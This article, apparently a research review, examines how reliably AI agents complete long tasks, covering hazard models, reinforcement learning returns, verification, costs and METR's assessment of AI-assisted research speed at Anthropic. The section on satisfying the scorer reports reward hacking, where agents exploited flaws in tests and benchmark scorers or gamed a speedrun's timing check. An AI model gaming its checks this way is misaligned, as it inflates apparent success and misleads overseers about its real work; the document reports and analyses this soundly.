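The successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the safe kind, so the averages alone make it look as if the agent becomes less likely to fail as it goes on. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

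More generally, Zhao shows that any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks whose hazard rises, however steeply, provided the tasks differ enough from one another. Opus 4.6 has a β of about 0.6, so its curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard, and measuring the curve more precisely would not show which is correct. This removes most of the reason to prefer a Weibull curve to a log-logistic one, which was that the Weibull seemed to describe the process of failure.

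A company needs different precautions in each of the three cases. If the hazard falls during a task, a supervisor should concentrate on the start. If it rises, it is better to split long tasks into short ones and check each result. If the hazard is constant but tasks differ, the company gains most from learning which tasks are risky and giving those to people.

### What repeated runs add

Running the same task more than once provides some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant, an agent that completes a one-hour task twice has survived two hours at the same level of risk, so its chance of succeeding twice on a one-hour task equals its chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task. In the example above, both are 58%.

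If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour of a two-hour task is safer than the first. Succeeding at two one-hour tasks is then less likely than succeeding at one two-hour task, and as likely as succeeding at one task longer than two hours. If the hazard rises, the matching task is shorter than two hours. Zhao uses 1/k for the number of times the original task's length must double to reach the matching task's length. This number is 1 if the hazard is constant, above 1 if it falls, and below 1 if it rises.

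For GPT-5 on METR's first suite, 1/k was estimated at 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.54. Succeeding twice on a one-hour task was about as likely as succeeding once on a 75-minute task, which suggests a rising hazard. The other four leading models on that suite gave similar results. Zhao found no model whose interval lay entirely above 1 in any of the main versions of the analysis, so the repeated runs provide no evidence for the falling hazard that Hamilton and Ord inferred.

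Evidence for a rising hazard is weaker on METR's current suite. Only five leading models there had enough runs made at different times, and three of them had intervals entirely below 1. The interval for Opus 4.6 just included 1. When Zhao used only tasks with timed human attempts, or only tasks with estimated times, no leading model's interval lay entirely below 1. Mixing the two kinds of task may therefore have produced part of the effect.

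The method also needs several conditions that METR's data can't confirm:

- Repeated runs must be independent once the task is fixed. A shared technical fault would make runs agree too often, which looks like a rising hazard. Zhao reduced this risk by comparing runs from different batches.
- Longer tasks must not come from a riskier mix of tasks than short ones.
- The overall curve must really be log-logistic.
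- A four-hour task must behave like a one-hour task that continues for three more hours.

The last condition seems the least likely to hold. A four-hour task debugging a complex system may involve a kind of difficulty that a one-hour task never does, which would make it riskier from the first minute. Zhao acknowledges that the data fit this explanation as well as they fit a hazard that rises while the agent works. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to stop the same task at several points and run each version many times. The paper is new and has a single author. AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, though Zhao checked the proofs and results.

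### Watching errors step by step

Artificial tasks avoid some of these problems because researchers can set the number of steps and check each one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues took this approach in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2026). They argue that small gains in accuracy per step can produce large gains in the length of task a model completes. With independent steps, as in the invoice example, the longest task that a model completes with probability s has this many steps, where p is its accuracy per step:

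n = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes 22-step tasks 80% of the time. Raising accuracy to 99.5% extends that to 44 steps, and 99.9% extends it to 223. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 points between 99% and 99.9%, even though the model could complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. This is a good reason not to infer from a flattening benchmark that agents have stopped improving.

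The same paper reports that models became more likely to make a mistake once their own earlier mistakes were in the text they were reading. Where that happens, steps aren't independent, and a formula based on accuracy at the start of a task will overestimate how far the model gets.

Mittal, whose study of nine models was discussed earlier under scaling laws, also found that agents' average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The first error usually came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard.

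But a constant hazard would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent on a 30-step task has a 5% chance of error at each step until it makes one, and then gets every later step wrong. Its average accuracy is 76% over the first ten steps and 27% over the last ten, even though a run with no errors so far always has the same 5% chance of error at the next step. To show a rising hazard, Mittal would have to report the error rate among runs that had made no mistake so far. The figures do support the conclusion that these agents seldom repair their errors, so one error is often enough to spoil the task.

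Mittal also tested whether agents fail on long tasks because they have to read too much text. For three of the tasks, one version gave the agent only a summary of its state and its recent history. Success then fell faster with the number of steps than when the agent could see everything. Another version gave the agent all the operations at once, and success fell at about the usual rate from a lower starting point. The number of dependent steps therefore seems to matter more than the length of the text or conversational back-and-forth, although a better summary might have helped.

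The study's projections for longer tasks need more caution. Mittal reports an average accuracy of 61% per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The projection would make sense if Mittal calculated it separately for each model and task, then averaged the results, because a few very accurate combinations would raise the average. It would then be another example of the mixing that Zhao describes.

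How quickly success falls also depends on the kind of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under 5 minutes to more than 2 hours. In software engineering, the average score, which included partial credit for finished subtasks, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, which includes merging data files and checking policy documents against each other, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

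The invoice company's work is closer to document processing, so those results suggest that its agent would make many errors on short assignments but might be only slightly less reliable on longer ones. A curve fitted mainly to software tasks would mislead the company about both, since it predicts near-perfect results on short tasks and a steep fall on long ones.

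## What post-training and reasoning compute add

Developers can make an agent more reliable without a larger pre-training run by training it further on tasks that a program can score, or by letting it use more computation on each task. Both methods can turn occasional success into regular success, but they require a way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### From occasional to regular success

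In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training procedure compares the scores. It starts from this quantity:

advantage of an attempt = its score − the group's average score

Suppose an agent processes a difficult invoice 16 times and gets it right 4 times. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus this average, which is +0.75 for a right attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. Training raises the probability of the text the model wrote in the right attempts and lowers it for the wrong ones.

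Post-training can improve reliability directly. An agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16), but only a 0.03% chance of succeeding in all of five attempts (pass^5). If training raises the chance per attempt to 90%, pass@16 hardly changes, while pass^5 rises to 59%.

The method works less well on rare failures. When all 16 attempts at a task get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. At 99% success, only 15% of groups of 16 contain a failure, and at 99.9%, fewer than 2% do. The training recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) permanently drops any problem the model solves at least 90% of the time, because this raised the average score. A developer aiming for 99.9% would have to keep those problems and run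 many attempts from which the model learns nothing.

### Whether training adds new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. In the second case, the abilities a model gains in pre-training limit what reinforcement learning can achieve.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems and tested each model before and after training. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was that the trained model was more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt (higher pass@1) but left more problems unsolved after 1,024 attempts (lower pass@1024).

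Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves one in 50% of attempts and the other in 0.5%. Training raises the first success rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 25% to 48%, while pass@1024 falls from almost 100% to 50%. An employer would prefer the trained model, since nobody can delegate work to an agent that succeeds once in 200 attempts.

On BoxNet, by contrast, a planning puzzle that Qwen rarely solved before training, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues prove that training can produce such a gain merely by making rare strategies more common, so the gain does not necessarily show a new ability. Even after training, the model's first-attempt success rate was far below the 34% of problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts before training.

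The strategies give mixed evidence. On 240 questions, the trained Qwen used an average of 2.7 different strategies per question, down from 3.2 before training. Yet 13% of its answers used a strategy that the untrained model hadn't used in any of its 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy is new, because a strategy with a 5% chance of appearing in each answer would be missing from all 16 about 44% of the time.

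These are fairly small models with short training runs, so the experiment can't settle the question for leading agents. It does show that most of the gain in reliability doesn't require new abilities. The gain is uncertain outside the training subject. Training on the same mathematics problems improved both models' mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse, so a company can't assume that an agent trained on mathematics and code has become more dependable at handling invoices.

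### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues set out to make the returns to reinforcement learning as predictable as those to pre-training. In experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), they found that the success rate on unseen problems followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. In the largest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

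The best recipe had a ceiling of about 61% on mathematics problems like those in training. Its B was about 2, so three times the midpoint compute gives 90% of the possible gain and ten times gives 99%. Beyond that, more of the same training adds almost nothing, although the model still fails about four attempts in ten.

Developers can raise the ceiling by changing something other than the amount of training. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Longer answers, larger batches of problems and a larger model also raised it. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute the smaller one used. A smooth trend across successive models may therefore consist of many curves, each with its own ceiling. Extending the trend assumes that developers will keep finding ways to raise the ceiling,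 which nobody can predict from a single curve.

It is also hard to tell in advance when performance will level off. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to two training runs, and the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When they extended the runs to nearly twice the compute, one followed the straight line more closely and the other levelled off. Both fits predicted mathematics scores well but were less dependable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues tested only mathematics and code, and left agents that act over many steps to future work.

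### Poor returns on a small base

Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), used charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models to estimate the returns to reinforcement learning and reasoning compute. Raising the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 20% to 80% took about 100 times more reasoning compute, or about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. At that rate, ten times more reinforcement learning compute raises the score only about as much as letting the model think three times longer.

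A likely reason is that the model learns very little from each attempt. In pre-training, it can learn from every token, but a long task scored as pass or fail provides at most one bit of information on average, however much the agent writes. For tasks that take about a million tokens, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the information gained per unit of compute at around a millionth of that from pre-training. The average reaches one bit only when the agent succeeds half the time. At a 99% success rate, it falls to 0.08 bits, which is another reason why rare failures take a lot of compute to train away.

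Developers could accept these returns while reinforcement learning was a small part of the total. If it grows tenfold from 1% of pre-training compute, total training compute rises by only 9%. Once it equals pre-training compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from the developer xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and that after one more tenfold increase, reinforcement learning could no longer grow much without a large increase in total compute.

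Ord's ratio rests mainly on one company's results in one subject, and the first of its charts had no numbers on the compute axis. The ratio also describes the effect of adding training compute, not of improving the training recipe, and Khatri and colleagues found large differences between recipes. The point about the small base is stronger because it is arithmetic and would hold at any ratio. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of all training compute, it can't grow much faster than the total for long.

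### Is the fast trend a one-time gain?

This arithmetic suggests that the fast growth in time horizons since 2024 could be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) argues this. It puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and predicts a return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of compute spending. Agents would still be roughly two years ahead of the old trend after that, because two years at the faster pace produce horizons about ten times longer than two years at the slower one.

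The slowdown had not begun by early 2026. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, released six months apart, the 50% horizon doubled every 3.4 months, and the lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview in March fits the same pace.

A commenter on the post saw signs that growth in the 80% horizon had slowed to its earlier rate after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Zhao's fitted curves partly support this, since they imply an 80% horizon of about 41 minutes for o3 and 67 minutes for Opus 4.6, ten months later. But Naam puts Mythos at 4 hours, and with it included the apparent slowdown disappears and the 80% horizon has doubled about every four months since o3. However, these figures come from different fits, and one model near the limit of METR's tasks is weak evidence against a slowdown.

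Results from later in 2026 don't show an obvious stall either. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts agents into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, compared with 1.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. These scores are only weak evidence about task length, and METR's old suite can no longer measure how fast the strongest models are improving.

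The predicted slowdown may still happen, since the prediction runs to the end of 2027. Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the temporary gain is continuing or has been replaced by something else, such as better training methods. Forecasts that use a four-month doubling time therefore depend on a cause that nobody outside the companies has identified.

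### Longer thinking

The simplest way to use reasoning compute is to let the model write more intermediate steps before it answers or acts. Ord finds that a hundredfold increase commonly raises scores from about 20% to 80% on tests that need a lot of reasoning, though scores level off earlier for some combinations of model and test.

In one comparison that Ord describes, reinforcement learning gave a modest gain at a fixed length of reasoning. It helped much more by enabling the model to make good use of about 30 times more text. That longer reasoning adds to the cost of every task, while training is a one-time cost for the developer.

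### Repeated attempts and the checker

An agent can also attempt a task several times and keep an answer that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the checker never makes a mistake, the chance of success within k independent attempts is the agent's pass@k:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

As with agent B earlier, an agent with an 80% success rate can reach 99.9% within five attempts if a checker can tell when an attempt has succeeded. It needs only 1.25 attempts on average because it stops at the first success. An agent that succeeds half the time needs up to ten attempts to reach 99.9%. A company with such a checker can therefore use repeated attempts to get reliability that would otherwise require years of progress on the trends in the previous section.

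Whether attempts are independent matters as much as the checker. In METR's data, agents that attempted a task repeatedly usually succeeded every time or failed every time. More attempts don't help on a task that the agent always fails.

Most office work has no perfect checker. Suppose the invoice agent prepares a draft entry, and a program compares it with the order before any payment goes out. The program accepts 95% of right entries and 10% of wrong ones. The agent gets clear invoices right in 80% of attempts and handwritten ones in 20%, and tries again whenever the program rejects a draft. Assuming independent attempts, the results are:

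| Invoices and attempts | Right entry accepted | Wrong entry accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, one attempt | 76% | 2% | 22% |
| Clear, up to 20 | 97.4% | 2.6% | almost none |
| Handwritten, one attempt | 19% | 8% | 73% |
| Handwritten, up to 20 | 70% | 30% | 0.2% |

Allowing 20 attempts instead of one raises the success rate on handwritten invoices from 19% to 70%, but also raises the share of wrong payments from 8% to 30%. After one attempt, the company would usually know that it had no acceptable entry and could give the invoice to a clerk, whereas after 20 it has an entry for nearly every invoice and can't tell which ones are wrong.

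The share of accepted entries that are right is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here s is the chance that the checker accepts a right entry, and f is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so more attempts can't improve this share. For 99.9% of accepted entries to be right on clear invoices, the program could accept only about one in 260 wrong entries, instead of one in ten. Beyond a few attempts, improving the checker helps far more than adding computing power.

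Voting doesn't need a checker. The agent completes the task several times, and the software takes the most common answer. If the agent is right 80% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, a vote of five is right 94% of the time, and a vote of 21 reaches 99.9%. If the agent is right only 40% of the time, a vote of five lowers its success rate to 32%. Voting works better when the wrong answers differ, because the right answer can then win with less than half the votes. It also requires answers that software can compare, such as amounts or account numbers, whereas long reports will hardly ever match.

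### Longer runs with feedback

On research and engineering tasks, an agent often improves one solution for hours while a program scores each version. Zheng and colleagues measured the returns to this kind of work in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, whose accuracy in predicting scores came up earlier under scaling laws. They model the score at time t as:

score / (1 − score) = eᴬ × (t / t₀)^κ

The constant A sets the score at the first measurement, t₀, and κ sets how fast the score grows. Each doubling of running time multiplies the odds on the left-hand side by 2^κ. Both constants depend on the model's benchmark results and the kind of task, so models can start with similar scores and diverge as they keep running, as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did in formal mathematics.

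Benchmark results improved the predictions only a little. The full method had an average error of 2.3 points, compared with 2.5 for a separate curve for each model without benchmark data. The paper also reports that engineering benchmarks track final scores in systems work while scientific-reasoning benchmarks track continued improvement, but this finding is based on only five models per category.

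Average returns were small. Raising the average score from 38 to 45 took 2.5 to 3 times more running time, which implies a κ of roughly 0.27. At that rate, an average score of 90 would require thousands of times more running time, though nobody has tested the curve that far. These scores can reflect partial progress, so they aren't success rates. But Ord's figure for mathematics corresponds to a κ of about 0.6, which suggests that extra reasoning on a mathematics problem improves results much more than extra hours on an open-ended project.

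The average gain also doesn't show which agents still benefit. When the predicted average gain halves, the predicted share of tasks on which a model improves at all falls by about 70%. In systems optimisation, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro had made at least 91% of their later gains when 60% of the allotted time had passed, while GLM 5.2 had made 72%. An agent that stops improving late in a run may have found its improvements early.

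Zheng and colleagues use this to decide when to stop a run. At each checkpoint, their method predicts the gain from the next interval and from all the remaining time, and continues if either gain justifies the time it would take. They tested the method on recorded runs, fitting it without the long runs of the model being tested. It saved 33% of the time and lost 2.4% of the score on the AutoLab benchmark, and saved 31% and lost 3.3% on EdgeBench. When it saved half the time on AutoLab, it kept 91% of the score, compared with 77% for stopping every run at a fixed time.

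The EdgeBench data are averages over runs, and the team has not yet released its AutoLab runs, so outsiders can't reproduce the full result. In both benchmarks, a program records the best verified score so far, so a bad revision never lowers the result. An agent that edits a live customer database has no such protection, and another hour of work can leave the database worse than before.

### What long tasks cost

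METR gives agents enough computing power for their performance to level off, so a longer horizon doesn't show whether the agent is affordable. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) therefore calculates an hourly cost by dividing the cost of running an agent on a task by the time a person would need. It uses a METR chart of performance against cost, in which human software engineers cost $120 an hour.

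The agents' lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Longer tasks cost more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. These prices are for attempts that fail half the time. Even if a company could recognise failures for free, it would pay $240 for each GPT-5 attempt at a two-hour task and about $480 for each success, compared with $240 for an engineer.

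Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and he expects practical use to fall further and further behind METR's trend. But the chart compares only a few models, and he did not plot their costs against release date. Some of OpenAI's prices were estimates that may have been several times too high. Agents with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, but that doesn't show that costs rose steadily over time.

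A METR (2026) note from July proposes a measure that includes cost. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and human workers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. The expenditure horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest.

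The dollar figures depend heavily on how much a 1% speedup is assumed to cost people. At $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and at $10,000, it rises to $14,400. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs, and METR thinks a better setup could avoid many of them. It expects the same improvements would then cost less, but the expenditure horizons and the largest speedups wouldn't change much. The Decoder notes that the test leaves out newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says achieves similar performance with 26% fewer compute steps.

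Cost matters most to a forecast of broad use when tasks are long. At $13 an hour, five minutes of invoice work costs about $1, so the company could afford several attempts or a vote. If agents could first complete a task at ten times the human price, companies would wait for the price to fall. That would take about two years if the cost of a given ability fell threefold a year. If each new ability arrived at a higher multiple of the human price than the last, the wait would grow, and dates forecast from the time horizon would be too early by a growing margin.

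### Learning to satisfy the scorer

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the scoring program rewards, whether or not the work is good. Suppose an agent solves a programming task properly in 20% of attempts and exploits a flaw in the tests in 5%. A group of 16 attempts then has a 56% chance of including the exploit at least once, and when it does, training strengthens the exploit along with any proper solutions. If the exploit is easier to repeat than a proper solution, it may become the agent's usual method. The agent's pass^k on those tests would then rise even though it had not become more reliable at solving the task properly.

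Agents also exploit scorers outside their own training, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's time-horizon tests. In the speedrun, some agents' changes stopped the training run at the first check that reached the target, or froze part of the model just before that point. These changes improved the measured time but depended on the exact target and would not have helped with other models.

Chance can also distort scores. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will partly select lucky runs. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions more than 40 times each. The contest's maintainer then reviewed the changes behind the two best models' remaining gains, and judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting.

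## Whether the inputs behind the trend will keep growing

Models improve because developers buy more chips, run more experiments, find better methods and hire more people. A trend plotted against release dates stays straight only while the combined effect of these inputs grows at its usual rate. In Pimpale and colleagues' tests, release dates usually predicted scores better than training compute did, but forecasters can't tell from dates that one of the inputs is about to slow down or speed up.

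### How fast each input grows

Developers use compute for experiments as well as for the large training runs that produce their models. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. Whitfill and colleagues, who built the compute-based model described earlier, collect or estimate growth rates for most of the inputs behind the trend.

| Input | Growth per year | Basis and uncertainty |
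|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 to 5 times | Outside estimates for the largest models |
| Experiment compute | Roughly exponential, with no separate rate | OpenAI's total research compute, reconstructed from tax filings and spending estimates |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3.5 times | 95% interval from 1.9 to 37 times |
| Staff | 1.6 times | OpenAI only |

Growth in experiment compute gets too little attention compared with record training runs. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and in one calculation they assume that training takes only a tenth of the total.

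The figure for algorithmic efficiency has such a wide interval because it is inferred from the growth in the time horizon that compute can't explain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times more training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer if methods stay the same. They attribute the rest of the growth to better methods, including post-training.

On that estimate, a horizon that doubles every seven months requires effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to grow about 14-fold a year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency has to grow about threefold. A four-month doubling time requires effective compute to grow about 98-fold a year, so with the same growth in training compute, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 22-fold. Either algorithmic efficiency has improved much faster since 2023, or the 2.8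 figure, which comes from two families of open models, is too low for leading models. The rapid growth of reinforcement learning from a small base could explain part of the difference.

### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues build their forecast on two assumptions. First, the horizon Y depends only on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C:

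Y = F(A × C)

Second, experiments improve the methods:

dA/dt ∝ A¹⁻ᵝ × Eᵞ

E is experiment compute. The constant γ (λ in the paper) sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows steadily, A ends up growing γ/β times as fast, measured in logarithms. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total research compute, the result is:

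growth of Y = ε × (1 + γ/β) × growth of research compute

ε is the percentage by which the horizon grows for each 1% of extra training compute. The paper gives rough values of 0.45 for ε and 0.95 for γ/β, which make the multiplier about 0.9. The horizon then doubles about every 7 months if research compute quadruples every year, or about every 14 months if compute only doubles every year.

To test the first assumption, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in the same family share nearly the same methods. A single slope between the logarithms of compute and horizon explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them.

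They then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. In this scenario, the projected horizon at 50% success reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. A one-week horizon arrives two years late, or seven years late if each increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last. A one-month horizon at 80% success also arrives seven years late.

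The delay grows with both task length and success rate, because a slowdown affects only the doublings that are still to come:

delay = doublings left when the slowdown begins × increase in doubling time

If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14 when the 50% horizon is four doublings short of some target, the horizon reaches that target 28 months later than it would have at the original pace. Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is another 6.1 doublings behind, so its delay is almost six years. A compute slowdown therefore pushes back forecasts of unsupervised work further than forecasts of benchmark records.

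The 2029 and 2033 dates are outdated because they assume the old seven-month doubling time. With the recent four-month doubling time, agents would pass more milestones before 2028, and the delays to the rest would be shorter.

### Power, chips and money

Fivefold annual growth in training compute is hard to sustain for long. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run costs $1 billion and uses 1 gigawatt of power, and that chips do 40% more work per dollar and per watt each year. After two years of fivefold growth, the largest run would cost about $13 billion and use 13 gigawatts. After three years, it would cost about $46 billion. A developer can ease the power problem, but not the cost, by spreading a run over several sites or letting it take longer.

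Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument from Epoch AI that compute growth will slow because lead times are lengthening. A company that must commit to a data centre further in advance has to bet more money on demand it can't yet observe.

Rising hardware prices could also slow the growth of compute. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that investment in data centres and the prices of direct inputs such as memory chips have both risen sharply. Whitfill and colleagues convert OpenAI's projected spending into compute by assuming that computing gets cheaper as fast as it did from 2018 to 2025. If expensive memory slows that improvement, the same budget buys less compute and the delays get longer.

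Investment in compute depends partly on how reliable agents become. Carollo and colleagues attribute the investment to current and expected demand, yet they find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. If agents stay too unreliable for firms to delegate much work to them, revenue could fall short of investors' expectations, and companies might never build the compute that would have improved the agents.

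### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Progress could also speed up without faster growth in training compute if AI systems take over enough of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence for this. It draws on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data on training, staffing and unreleased models, and on interviews with about 15 employees.

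After weighing all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae, METR considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

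The result depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. An earlier estimate of 1.7, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, left out some of the newest internal models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, but not fast enough to explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly assisted them and rarely made fully autonomous contributions.

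Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Anthropic had invited METR in and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had an interest in the result. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions relied on the redacted material. This gives readers some protection, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

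### Was Anthropic catching up?

A company that is behind its competitors can improve quickly by adopting methods they have already found. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up this way. METR's own analysis gives this argument some support. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

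METR says Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. The growth rate before October 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would exaggerate any later increase. According to an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but became convinced that the acceleration was real.

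Ord raised a different objection, also reported by 80,000 Hours. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the acceleration to about 1.4. This fits METR's finding on training compute, because a developer's compute can rise in steps while its average growth rate stays the same. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the index was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. If so, the public evidence for a doubling does not fully justify METR's confidence in it.

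The 1.4 figure, which includes other companies' models, is more relevant than the 1.9 for forecasting the best agents available from any company. A company's rise from second place to first doesn't mean the best available model is improving faster.

Progress across the industry had already sped up by then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. Epoch's figure of 14 ECI points a year, quoted earlier, is the pace after that acceleration. Anthropic's index can speed up while Epoch's doesn't because the two appear to contain different tasks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's has more programming and agent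 tasks, while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch's.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster researchers would have to be working if AI were the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose both used to contribute equally. If total progress doubles and training compute keeps its old pace, efficiency must improve three times as fast. Cotra's range is 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it came from AI.
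2. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace takes even more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is 10 times.

Anthropic's employees reported a similar figure in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity isn't the same as the whole company's speed. In July, Kwa (2026) had estimated a lower bound from code output. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. His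 estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

Cotra's second step assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes this. If AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. He uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

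software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

If software progress has tripled while research compute stayed on its old trend, labour must have sped up 7.4 times. If research compute also rose to three times its old trend, labour need only have sped up threefold. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

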